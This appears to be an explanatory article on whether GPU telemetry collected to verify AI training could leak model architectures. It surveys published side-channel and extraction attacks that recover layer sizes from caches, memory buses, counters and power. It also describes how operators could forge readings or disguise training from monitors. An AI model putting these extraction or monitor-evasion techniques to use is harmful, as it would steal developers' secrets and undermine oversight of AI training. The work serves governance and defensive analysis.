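# Accelerator Telemetry as a Side Channel for Proprietary Model Architectures

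## What accelerators report, and why developers keep architectures secret

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Readings of its power draw, heat, memory use and data exchange with other chips are called telemetry. Data-centre staff collect telemetry to find faults and plan cooling. Researchers on AI governance have proposed that a regulator, a cloud provider or a treaty partner could also use it to check whether the chips are training a large AI model and whether their owner declared the job truthfully.

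A verifier uses readings such as power draw and memory use to learn what kind of job a chip is running. These readings also vary with the design of the particular model, so they may reveal information that many developers guard as a trade secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues for verification because a company or state that suspects its rivals of breaking a rule has a reason to break it too, and verifiable reports could remove the suspicion. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) also supports better visibility, but adds that monitoring must not leak model architectures, training data or application logic.

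### Layers, weights and the work of training

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of stored numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about 1.05 million weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output. Training sets the weights, but designers choose the architecture, which consists of the types, number, sizes and connections of the layers. Any number the designers set themselves is a hyperparameter. Layer width and the number of layers are hyperparameters of the architecture, while batch size (how many examples the network processes together) is a hyperparameter of how the job runs.

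For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitoring method on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It had 8 layers, a width of 1,024 and 168 million parameters, or weights. A competent engineer could build a similar network from this description, but would still have to train it.

Using a finished model is called inference. It consists of forward passes, in which numbers go in at the first layer and an answer comes out at the last. Training adds two phases, which *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses to distinguish it from inference. The first is a backward pass, which calculates how a change in each weight would alter the error, and the second is an optimizer update, which changes the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead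 Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as running only the forward pass on it. The optimizer update spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. Power draw dips during these transfers, and Gargiulo and Kulp found this dip to be the most recognizable sign of training.

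Training on a large cluster also produces a regular pattern in power draw. Thousands of chips compute, then pause to combine their results before the next step, so the cluster's total power rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular pattern, because the serving software constantly adds and drops users' requests.

### From the facility meter to the probe on the cable

The coarsest signal is a whole site's electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce AI agreements, puts the load of 10,000 H100-class chips at about 10 megawatts, which does not by itself distinguish an AI site from other large consumers. How the load varies over time is more useful than its size. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows in simulations that a meter taking two readings a second can pick out the training cycle, but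 it has no measurements from a real multi-GPU site. The electricity company can read such a meter, and so can an inspector with access to the input cable. The chips' operator cannot rewrite a well-secured meter's readings, but can generate power off the grid or make the cycle irregular. In small training runs, making the cycle irregular enough to defeat the detector raised the computing needed for the same result by 93 to 267%. The cycle's speed depends on the size of the model, but also on batch size, how the job is spread over the chips, the network and the hardware, so a single frequency cannot reveal any one of them on its own.

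Inside the machine, the usual source is NVML, the management library that NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, supplies with its data-centre GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari read nine NVML signals once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory are, and how much memory is in use;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between the GPU and its host computer.

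Polling the nine signals did not measurably slow the job. NVML can also list the programs running on the GPU by name, with the memory each has allocated. A carelessly chosen program name could reveal more than any one of the nine signals.

Whoever administers the machine can read NVML, and that access also makes the readings weak evidence. A cloud customer controls only the programs he runs, but an operator who owns the hardware controls the software that every reading passes through. The operator could send invented values, or replay a recording of permitted work while running something else. Monfared and colleagues add that even high-end chips such as the H100 have no built-in sealed log, and that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the device's counters. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method needs tamper-resistant readings and a signed channel to the verifier before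 it can work against an owner.

Performance counters are hardware registers that count events such as instructions executed or bytes loaded. A profiling tool can read them separately for each kernel, which is one program launched on the GPU, typically to carry out one operation of a layer. This gives much more detail than NVML, which averages over a great many kernels, but it slows the job down. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% for one monitoring scheme of this kind, meaning that a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. NVIDIA's drivers have restricted the counters to administrators since a 2018 paper showed that GPU side-channel attacks were practical, according to the company's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* help page. Administrators can open them to particular users or to everyone. A verifier who asks for per-kernel counters is therefore asking for data that the manufacturer already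 treats as a leak, and an owner who controls the host could forge them as easily as NVML readings.

Memory traffic and traffic between chips can reveal still more detail. NVML and the counters supply totals, whereas equipment that monitors the transfers may record their order, timing and addresses. A cloud provider can see how much data its machines exchange, but observing individual memory accesses requires special equipment or a program that shares the hardware. Operators can distort these measurements by adding useless transfers, which slows the system somewhat. Kimpson and colleagues also caution that network taps depend on hardware under the operator's control.

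The fastest readings come from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a current, around the cables that feed one NVIDIA H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. Five seconds of recording gave them 50 million values, while NVML, read once a second, gives five values per signal in that time. This method requires physical access, probably with inspectors on site. The operator cannot edit the trace, so disguising a workload means changing the computation itself. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four such disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69%.

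More detailed readings are not always more trustworthy. NVML and the counters, the readings an owner can forge most easily, fall in the middle of this range. A verifier who distrusts the owner must use either the facility meter, which shows little about any one model, or a recording from the cable, which is ten million times denser than one NVML signal read once a second.

### When a reading becomes a side channel

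A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something the computation was not meant to disclose. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists the effects that attackers have used against neural networks: power consumption, electromagnetic emissions, running time, the contents of shared caches, memory access patterns and traces left when a GPU switches jobs. None of these attacks requires a software flaw. Most earlier side-channel research concerned cryptography, where the secret is a short key. A neural network has several secrets of very different sizes, including its architecture, its weights and users' inputs.

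Whether a reading counts as a side channel depends on how someone uses it. Power draw is routine data when a technician uses it to check the cooling, but it becomes a side channel when a competitor uses it to work out layer widths. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine signals privacy-preserving because collecting them requires no access to weights, training data or hyperparameters. That is true, but it doesn't establish what someone could infer from the signals. They cite a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues recovered the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp put their coil in the same place to help verifiers.

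### Thieves, cloud providers and verifiers

An attacker without permission can use only the signals within reach. Some attackers hold a probe to the device, which is easier when the device is a camera or a drone than when it is in a guarded data centre. Others rent time on the machine that runs the victim's model and measure how the victim's job disturbs their own program. Most of the security literature is about these unauthorized attackers, and its experiments test how much they can learn with limited access.

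The cloud provider starts from a far better position. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies about what they collect. Billing records show which hardware a customer rented and for how long, and are hard for the customer to alter. Providers also log power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some log how busy each accelerator and its memory are. By design, they do not normally keep or inspect code, data or hyperparameters, though Heim and colleagues concede that analysing some metadata could expose details of a customer's data. The developer has agreed to this collection by contract and can move to another provider or build its own data centre. The arrangement is still delicate because companies such as Google rent accelerators to model developers while competing with them.

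A developer must give a verifier data because a law or treaty requires it, and cannot switch to another verifier. The verifier may also hold more useful data than any thief. In Kimpson's scheme, inspectors get temporary access to the operator's own hardware, record the declared jobs one by one, and later compare hours of live readings with those recordings. A thief would have to build such a labelled collection alone, on other machines. A national regulator would also hold readings from several competing developers in one place, and under a treaty the verifier might answer to a rival state.

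O'Gara and colleagues warn that data shared with a government agency becomes more vulnerable to leaks. They also warn that the risk of leaks could undermine the purpose of the rules, because developers could copy breakthroughs from leaked information, and fear of leaks alone might push them to work faster. Data could leak even from an honest verifier if a third party stole the archive.

### What an architecture is worth

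Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes size and architecture. Other developers publish their weights, which reveal the architecture, so secrecy is not a condition of doing business. The architectures of their released models are no longer secret, but successors may be in training on the monitored chips.

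The most obvious reason for secrecy is that good designs are expensive to find. A developer tries many variants and discards most of them, and a rival who learns which one survived can skip much of the search. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. The term "algorithmic insights" covers training techniques and other know-how as well as architecture, so the figure is an upper limit on what a leaked layer plan could be worth.

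An architecture also reveals a laboratory's plans and costs. An unusual type of layer in a training run shows where the laboratory expects progress, months before any product appears. The number of weights helps an outsider estimate costs. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a forward pass takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Training a model on *D* tokens, with every token using all *N* weights, therefore takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations. Someone who knows *N* and can guess *D* can estimate the cost of training, and *N* alone indicates the cost of serving each answer.

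An attacker who knows a model's architecture can train a substitute with the same structure and use it to test inputs meant to fool the original. Knowing how the layers are arranged also makes it easier to interpret measurements taken to recover the weights.

Whoever steals a model's weights has a working model without training anything, whereas someone who steals an architecture still needs data, training skill and a great deal of computing. For many developers the weights will be the greater loss, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow that a company might reasonably protect them at a higher level than its insights. They also found that experts rated human routes, such as careless talk and recruited insiders, as highly feasible for attackers of every grade. A rival may well learn more from one departing engineer than from a month of power readings. Still, RAND recommends compartmentalization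 above all other defences, which means keeping each secret with few people on few machines. Compulsory reporting works against this by adding a recipient whom the developer did not choose.

Telemetry is a more natural threat to architectures than to weights because an architecture takes far less data to describe. At two bytes each, the weights of Kimpson's small model fill 336 megabytes, and those of a model with a trillion weights would fill two terabytes. Researchers have extracted weights from the electromagnetic emissions of an NVIDIA GPU, but only for convolutional layers, a type common in image recognition. The main dimensions of an architecture fit in a few dozen bytes. Nine NVML signals read once a second yield 777,600 values in a day, far more than such a description needs, so a low sampling rate does not by itself protect an architecture. Whether the readings reveal it depends on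 how closely they follow the sizes of the layers.

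## How layer sizes show up in memory traffic, time and power

The layers of a transformer nearly all have the same shape, so two numbers describe much of its architecture. The width *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and the depth *L* is the number of layers. The width determines the size of the weight matrices, which the chip has to fetch from memory before it can use them. Fetching a larger matrix moves more bytes, takes longer and uses more energy, and telemetry can pick up all three.

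### Counting the weights

The first of a layer's two parts, attention, lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Attention multiplies the token's list of *d* numbers by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens, mixes their values according to how well their keys match the query, and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix. In the standard design each matrix has *d* rows and *d* columns, so attention has 4*d*² weights.

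The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. One matrix expands the token's list from *d* numbers to 4*d*, and another shrinks it back to *d*. Together they have 8*d*² weights. A layer therefore has about 12*d*² weights, and the whole model has about 12*Ld*². *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (Aßenmacher, Schulze and Heumann, 2021) used this formula to compare models of different shapes.

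The formula omits some small terms and the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. These tables make up a larger share of the weights in smaller models. For Kimpson's 8-layer model of width 1,024, the formula gives 101 million weights, but the model has 168 million, and the tables presumably account for most of the difference.

In a model with *d* = 4,096, *L* = 32 and two bytes per weight, the query, key and value matrices of one layer together hold 3*d*², or 50.3 million, weights and occupy 100.7 megabytes (MB). The attention output matrix occupies 33.6 MB and each of the two feed-forward matrices occupies 134.2 MB, so a layer occupies 402.7 MB. All 32 layers together hold about 6.4 billion weights and occupy 12.9 gigabytes (GB).

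### From bytes to milliseconds

The small, fast memory next to a chip's arithmetic units cannot hold 12.9 GB of weights, so they sit in a larger, slower memory. To generate one token for one user, the chip multiplies a single list of numbers by every matrix in the model. It reads each weight once, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and must read it again for the next token. The time per token is therefore at least the size of the weights divided by the memory bandwidth, the rate at which the memory delivers bytes.

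*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second. At that rate, the example model needs at least 3.8 milliseconds per token, which limits it to about 260 tokens a second. One layer needs at least 120 microseconds, including 30 for the query, key and value matrices. Memory bandwidth limits the speed, because the H100 would need only about 0.013 milliseconds for the whole token's arithmetic.

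Real software falls short of this limit by varying amounts. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) calculated a limit of 316 samples a second for a model of 1.48 billion weights on an RTX 3090 and measured 200, or 63% of the limit. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) ran Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion weights) on one A100 and measured 45 milliseconds per token. The minimum is about 32 milliseconds at the A100's bandwidth of about 2 terabytes a second, so the model ran at roughly 70% of the limit. Cohere (2026), a model developer, reports only 39% for one of its own models on an H100 with vLLM, a widely used serving program.

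Someone who times the tokens without knowing where in this range the software falls can determine the number of bytes only to within a factor of about 1.8. Timing a public model on the same chip and software would remove much of that uncertainty. The method also requires memory to be the bottleneck. On one of the small devices that *LazyWeights* (2026) tested, arithmetic was slower than memory, and compressing the weights saved little time.

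Energy use also rises with model size. Wang and colleagues measured an A100's power ten times a second while models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights each generated 256 tokens. The energy above idle was about 28 joules plus 58 joules per billion weights, a line that fitted the measurements almost perfectly. That sampling rate is far too low to distinguish individual layers, but it was enough to estimate the total number of weights. The models all came from one family and ran on one type of chip, so the same line would not fit other hardware or designs.

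### Two models with one total

Halving the width of a model and quadrupling its depth leaves 12*Ld*² unchanged. A model with *d* = 2,048 and *L* = 128 therefore has the same 6.4 billion weights as the example above, but each of its matrices is a quarter of the size.

| Bytes read for one token | Wide model (*d* = 4,096, *L* = 32) | Deep model (*d* = 2,048, *L* = 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices | 100.7 MB | 25.2 MB |
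| Attention output matrix | 33.6 MB | 8.4 MB |
| Each of the two feed-forward matrices | 134.2 MB | 33.6 MB |
| One layer | 402.7 MB | 100.7 MB |
| Whole model | 12.9 GB | 12.9 GB |

Someone who knows only that the chip read 12.9 GB per token cannot tell the wide model from the deep one. Their token times might differ, because the deep model launches four times as many kernels and each launch takes time. If launches added 20 microseconds per layer, the wide model would need at least 4.5 milliseconds per token and the deep one at least 6.4. But a larger model with fewer layers could also take 6.4 milliseconds.

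The quality of the model's answers would not reveal its depth and width either. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that, for a fixed number of weights, performance depended only weakly on depth and width, though the largest model it tested had 1.5 billion weights. Aßenmacher and colleagues trained two models of about 7.1 million weights each, one with 9 layers of width 256 and the other with 2 layers of width 544. With one training method, they scored 78.6 and 78.4 on a set of language tasks. Models of the same two shapes trained in the style of GPT-2 differed more, scoring 63.8 and 66.0. When shape affects performance this little, a rival gains less from learning it than from learning the total number of weights.

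Byte counts for individual kernels remove the ambiguity. If a kernel reads *b* bytes to compute queries, keys and values, and each weight occupies two bytes, then *b* = 6*d*² and *d* = √(*b*/6). A count of 100.7 MB gives *d* = 4,096, and 25.2 MB gives *d* = 2,048. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of relation for oversight.

The byte count does not have to be exact. The estimated width depends on the square root of the count, so a 10% error in the count shifts the estimate by only about 5%. Designers also prefer widths that are round numbers in binary. The four models Wang and colleagues measured have widths of 2,048, 3,584, 4,096 and 5,120, all multiples of 512. If the true width is 4,096, a count 10% too high gives an estimate of 4,296, and the nearest multiple of 512 is still 4,096.

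The observer needs to know which operation the bytes belong to, because a whole layer of the deep model occupies 100.7 MB, exactly as much as the query, key and value matrices of the wide model together. The kernel's name may help, since *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) found that each combination of layer type and size corresponds to a particular kernel call.

### Kernel boundaries and repeated layers

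An observer without access to counters can look for kernel boundaries in a timing or power trace. Hazy Research's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025), a blog post from a Stanford laboratory, explains that serving software normally divides a forward pass into dozens or hundreds of kernels. While one kernel finishes and the next starts, parts of the chip sit idle instead of loading weights. Setting up a kernel and shutting it down can each take several microseconds, according to an earlier post by Hazy Research (2025). A pause that long should be visible next to a 30-microsecond multiplication if the instrument is fast enough.

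Gargiulo and Kulp's coil takes about 300 samples in 30 microseconds, although the electrical components between the chip and the cable smooth out some of the fastest changes. Reading NVML once a second gives one value for about 260 tokens, and in that time the wide model runs through more than 8,000 layers.

Each layer produces a short pattern of activity. Wang and colleagues found that the five most time-consuming kernels took up more than 85% of token generation time, mostly for multiplying by weight matrices. The next layer runs the same kernels in the same order on matrices of the same size, so it produces nearly the same pattern, and the number of times the pattern appears per token is the number of layers.

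An observer can count repetitions without calibration. Someone with the wrong figure for bandwidth or bytes per weight will calculate the wrong width, but will still count 32 layers. The observer does need to know where each token ends. The last step of the forward pass, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary, marks that point. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, this step uses a matrix of 2,048 by 128,256 weights, about five times as many as 12*d*² gives for one of its layers.

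Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, while it ran this model. Their trace of one token shows the initial table lookup, 16 similar stretches for the 16 layers, and the long scoring step at the end. The conditions were favourable because they held the processor's clock speed constant, placed the probe directly at the processor and knew the number of layers beforehand. The model also ran on an ordinary processor, not a GPU. *Energon* (2025) reports that the number of steps in a consumer GPU's power trace grew in proportion to the number of layers, again with small models.

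### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The two phases of running a language model, prefill and decode, load the chip differently. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together, so the chip can apply each weight it fetches to every one of them. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time.

Multiplying *B* tokens by a matrix of *d*² two-byte weights takes 2*Bd*² operations and requires reading 2*d*² bytes, or *B* operations per byte read. An H100 can perform about 298 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The multiplication is therefore memory-bound below about 300 tokens, where its duration depends on the time needed to read the weights, and compute-bound above that, where it depends on the arithmetic.

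Wang and colleagues observed this shift in Llama-3-8B, where the feed-forward kernels went from about 95 operations per byte in prefill to about 8 in decode. Kernels also spend much of their time stalled. In prefill, busy arithmetic units caused about 37% of the stalls in the main multiplications. In decode, they caused 3 to 4%, and waiting for memory became the main cause.

A request therefore takes one long step to read the prompt, then a short step for each token of the answer. Qwen2.5-32B took 1.24 seconds to read a 4,096-token prompt on one A100, compared with 45 milliseconds for each token in a short conversation. The Raspberry Pi trace also shows one long block followed by shorter, similar ones. Someone who counts the short blocks learns the length of the answer, which is information about the user rather than the architecture.

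Decode time depends on the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight, while prefill time depends on the number of weights multiplied by the prompt length. An observer who submitted the prompt knows its length, so they can estimate the number of weights from the prefill time, then use that number and the decode time to estimate the bytes per weight.

Power often changes between the phases as well, though not on every chip. *AIMeter* (2025) recorded a peak nearly 90 watts higher in prefill than in decode for Llama2-7B. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found almost the same average power in both phases on a laptop GPU and a small embedded one, because moving data also uses a lot of power. The clock speed, which NVML also reports, may reveal the change where power does not. *AIMeter* measured a slower and less steady clock during prefill, and Wang and colleagues saw the clock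 slow down in the same phase on an embedded chip with a tight power limit.

Training is mostly compute-bound because each chip works on thousands of tokens at once. A kernel's running time then depends on *B* × *d*², so an observer who doesn't know the batch size *B* cannot calculate the width *d* from it. The layers still produce a repeating pattern, because the forward pass goes through all *L* of them in order and the backward pass goes through them in reverse.

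### What blurs the picture

**Batch size.** A server normally generates tokens for many users at once. With eight users, the chip still reads each weight matrix once per step but produces eight tokens, so dividing that traffic by the number of tokens would make the model look an eighth of its real size.

Conversations also add memory traffic, because the chip caches the keys and values of earlier tokens and reads them again at every step. In the wide model they take up about 0.52 MB per token, so eight conversations of 4,096 tokens add 17.2 GB per step, more than all the weights. Counts for individual kernels are more robust than totals, since the cache traffic occurs in the attention kernel, not in the kernels that multiply by the weight matrices. These counts become less exact with large batches, because the chip splits big multiplications into tiles and loads some data several times.

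**Numerical precision.** Many operators compress weights to one byte or half a byte each. At half a byte, the query, key and value matrices of a model of width 8,192 occupy 100.7 MB, the same as the wide model's at two bytes. A single model can also mix formats. The one on the Raspberry Pi used mostly 4-bit weights but 6-bit weights in the scoring step.

Attention splits its work among parallel units called heads. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the key and value matrices smaller. Llama-3-8B has a width *d* of 4,096, with 32 query heads but only 8 key and value heads, so its query, key and value matrices hold 1.5*d*² weights in total instead of the standard 3*d*². Assuming the standard formula would give a width of 2,896, which a designer is unlikely to choose. The output matrix still has *d*² weights, so it gives the correct width.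 Comparing the two counts also shows that four query heads share each key head.

The feed-forward part varies too. Llama models use three matrices there instead of two, which *PocketLLM* (2025) counts as 12*d*² weights instead of 8*d*². The dimensions in *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs* give 2.25*d*² for attention and 10.5*d*² for the feed-forward part. Over 80 layers of width 8,192, that makes 68.4 billion weights, while the 12*Ld*² rule gives 64.4 billion. The rule comes within 6% of the total because the smaller attention part nearly offsets the larger feed-forward part, but it would be misleading for interpreting a single kernel.

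**Mixture-of-experts layers** replace the feed-forward part with many versions of it, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights are active. At two bytes each, the weights occupy 61 GB of memory, but generating one token for one user reads only about 6.6 GB.

A large gap between memory in use and memory traffic could therefore point to this design, unless the serving software has reserved the spare memory for its cache. The gap narrows as the batch grows, because different tokens use different experts. With experts assigned at random, a batch of 16 tokens would use about 82 of the 128. Decode time is a poor guide to the number of active weights. Wang and colleagues found that this model decoded only 2.39 times as fast as Qwen2.5-32B, which uses nearly ten times as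 many weights per token. Choosing each token's experts took 19 to 28% of the decode time.

**Fused kernels.** Engineers can merge many kernels into one to avoid the pauses between them. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the entire forward pass of Llama 3.2 1B into a single kernel, and *FlashFormer* (Nrusimha, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar one for serving a single user. A per-kernel counter then shows only the total, which in the 6.4-billion-weight example is again 12.9 GB for both the wide and the deep model. A detailed recording over time might still show the layers repeating, but without clear pauses between them. This work began with small models and single users, and Cohere has since applied it to a model with 30 billion weights.

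Operators can split a large model across chips in two main ways. Tensor parallelism cuts every matrix into pieces and gives each chip one piece. If four chips share the wide model this way, each reads 25.2 MB for the queries, keys and values, as a single chip would for the deep model, but repeats the pattern 32 times. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of complete layers, so a chip reads the full 100.7 MB but repeats the pattern only 8 times. An observer who sees only one chip's counters can therefore infer the wrong width under tensor parallelism or the wrong depth under pipeline parallelism, while getting the other dimension right.

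Traffic between the chips shows whether the operator uses tensor or pipeline parallelism. With tensor parallelism the chips combine partial results in every layer, whereas with pipeline parallelism they pass data on only at the end of each group of layers. When Wang and colleagues divided Qwen2.5-32B among four A100s, communication took more than 60% of kernel time in decode with tensor parallelism and 5 to 10% with pipeline parallelism. With tensor parallelism each token took 54 milliseconds instead of 45, even though each chip read only a quarter of the weights. Multiplying 54 milliseconds by the combined bandwidth of the four chips would give an estimated model size of about 430 GB, nearly seven times the real size.

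## Recovering architectures from caches, memory traffic and GPU counters

Few attackers get clean byte counts for each kernel. Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups tested how much of an architecture they could reconstruct from poorer evidence: the behaviour of a cache they shared with the victim, the traffic on a circuit board, or GPU counters that NVIDIA had left open to every user. Nearly all their targets were image-recognition networks that are now about a decade old, so the specific attacks are mostly of historical interest, but the reasons they worked still apply.

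Most of the targets were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, and each filter responds to one kind of local pattern. The designer chooses the number and size of the filters separately for each layer, so an attacker has to recover many more numbers than for a standard transformer, whose layers are nearly identical.

### Counting blocks in a shared cache

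Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020), in *Cache Telepathy*, attacked networks running on CPUs, which cloud companies then often used for inference. They assumed the attacker was another customer of the same cloud who could query the victim's model and run his own program on the same chip, but had no administrator rights and knew nothing about the network in advance. He did know which library the victim used for matrix multiplication, and had studied how it worked.

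The leak comes from how the library handles a matrix too large for the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The library splits the matrix into blocks and works through them in a fixed order. The block size is public or easy to find out, so an attacker who can count the blocks can calculate the matrix's approximate size without seeing the numbers in it. The attacker's program shares a cache with the victim's and can detect when the victim's program starts another block, because the victim's cache use changes how long the attacker's own memory reads take.

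An attacker can then infer the architecture from the number and sizes of the matrix multiplications. In a network of fully connected layers, the number of multiplications equals the number of layers. In a convolutional layer, one dimension of the matrix is the number of filters, and another depends on the filter's width. Yan and colleagues also timed the gaps between multiplications. An unusually long gap suggested that the network was adding the outputs of two layers, as it does where a shortcut connection skips part of the network.

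Sometimes the block count gave only a range for a dimension, but the rules of network design often determined the exact value. In one layer of ResNet-50, a well-known 50-layer network, the measurements put a dimension between 68 and 384. That dimension has to equal the number of filters in the previous layer, measured as 118, times the square of the filter's width. A width of 1 gives 118, but a width of 2 gives 472, which is above the range, so the filter must be one pixel wide.

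Yan and colleagues measured their attack's success by how many candidate architectures remained afterward. To count the candidates before the attack, they assumed the attacker already knew the number and types of layers. They allowed 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 possible filter widths, or 352 combinations for each convolutional layer. They counted five distinct kinds of convolutional layer in VGG-16, a 16-layer network, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, candidates. ResNet-50 has far more because its shortcuts could connect the layers in many ways.

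| Remaining candidates | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | more than 5.4 × 10¹² | more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS library, with or without shared memory | 16 | 512 |
| Intel's MKL library, with shared memory | 64 | 6,144 |
| Intel's MKL library, without shared memory | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

"Shared memory" here means that the two programs use the same physical copy of the library, which gives a cleaner signal. Most cloud providers have disabled this sharing, so the results without it are more realistic, but they also vary the most. The noisier measurement could not track the simpler routine that MKL uses for small matrices, so it revealed almost nothing about one module of ResNet-50.

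The starting number of candidates depends partly on how layers are counted. In the 2018 preprint of the same work, Yan and colleagues counted every layer of VGG-16 separately and began with more than 10³⁵ candidates, but still ended with the same 16. The number left at the end is the better measure of what an attacker learns.

An attacker who wants a working copy can train every remaining candidate and keep the best. Assuming two GPU-days per network at $3 an hour, Yan and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2,000 for the 16 versions of VGG-16 and $74,000 for the 512 versions of ResNet-50. Hardly anyone could afford to train 16 versions of a large language model. But a competitor who only wants to know what a rival is building can skip the training, because the remaining candidates have the same hyperparameters as the real network or very similar ones.

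The experiment ran the victim's network on a single thread on a quiet machine, which in the 2018 version was a desktop workstation with a four-core processor. Large models now run on GPUs, where this measurement does not apply, although GPU libraries also split large multiplications into tiles.

### Addresses that encryption leaves visible

A chip that keeps its data in separate memory chips accesses it over wires. Encryption can hide the data, but the memory must still receive an address for each read or write, so anyone with a probe on the wires can see those addresses and their timing.

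Hua and others (2018) recovered the structure of convolutional networks on a specialized accelerator from its memory accesses. Yan and colleagues credit them with the first attack of this kind on a hardware accelerator, but point out that the attacker must see every memory address the victim uses, which is much more than a fellow cloud customer can see.

The addresses reveal the layers because each layer writes its output to memory and the next one reads it back. When the chip starts reading from a region it has just finished writing, a new layer has begun. The number of different addresses in each region gives the size of the layer's input, output and weights, and the layer's running time limits how much arithmetic it can contain. Shortcut connections are also visible, because a layer that adds in an older output reads from a region written several layers earlier.

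Several combinations of filter size, number of filters and spacing can produce the same observed sizes. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, Hua and others were left with 24 possible structures. When they trained all 24, accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. The real AlexNet scored 57.3%, and three of the wrong structures did slightly better, so an attacker who chose the most accurate one would have misidentified the design but still had a network at least as good.

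For SqueezeNet, a more compact network made of repeated modules, 329 combinations fitted the evidence. When Hua and others assumed that the modules were all alike, only nine remained. That assumption would be even more useful against a transformer.

*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang et al., 2019) extended the approach to GPUs, in a method later known as DeepSniffer. Inferring an architecture is harder on a GPU than on the simple accelerator in this experiment. A GPU library can carry out a convolution in seven different ways, and one layer may become more than ten kernels. A whole network launches between 65 and 1,500 kernels, and nothing marks where one layer ends. The GPU's caches also serve some reads, which therefore never reach the memory bus.

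Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who has bought a device, such as a self-driving car, that runs the same network as thousands of other devices. Inside it, the attacker can probe the PCIe link to the host computer, which shows when each kernel starts and finishes, and the memory bus, which shows the address, time and direction of each transfer. From these, the attacker can work out a kernel's duration, how much data it reads and writes, and how long ago another kernel produced the data it reads.

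Using these measurements alone, Hu and colleagues misidentified about 30% of the kernels, because some types of layer behave almost identically. They then borrowed a method from speech recognition that uses the surrounding words to identify an unclear one. The same approach works for layers because some types usually follow others. With this context, they could reconstruct the sequence of layers, then the connections between them, and finally their sizes.

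Hu and colleagues tested the recovered architecture by building substitute networks and using them to alter images to fool the original network. These attempts succeeded 75.9% of the time with the recovered architecture, compared with 14.6 to 25.5% without knowledge of the architecture. Methods that rely only on queries are much slower. Hu and colleagues cite 40 GPU-days to find a simple seven-layer network, even when the number and types of its layers are already known.

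The experiment used an NVIDIA K40, a GPU from 2013, and collected data with NVIDIA's own profiling tool instead of a physical probe. It therefore did not show whether a thief could collect such clean data from the wires. The substitution makes the result more relevant to a verifier, because a verifier with administrator rights would use a profiling tool.

*Hermes Attack* (2020) went further by reading the data itself. The PCIe traffic was unencrypted and included the commands and weights that the host sent to the GPU. Reconstructing a model required working out NVIDIA's undocumented formats, picking out the relevant packets and putting them in order. The paper reports complete copies of the models on three NVIDIA platforms, weights included, with the same accuracy as the originals. Strictly speaking, this is eavesdropping, not a side channel. Encrypting the link would stop it but would not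 hide the size and timing of the transfers.

### Neighbours on a shared GPU

All the attacks on wires require opening the machine. A cloud customer who shares a GPU with the victim can attack without doing so, and in 2018 could also read the GPU's performance counters.

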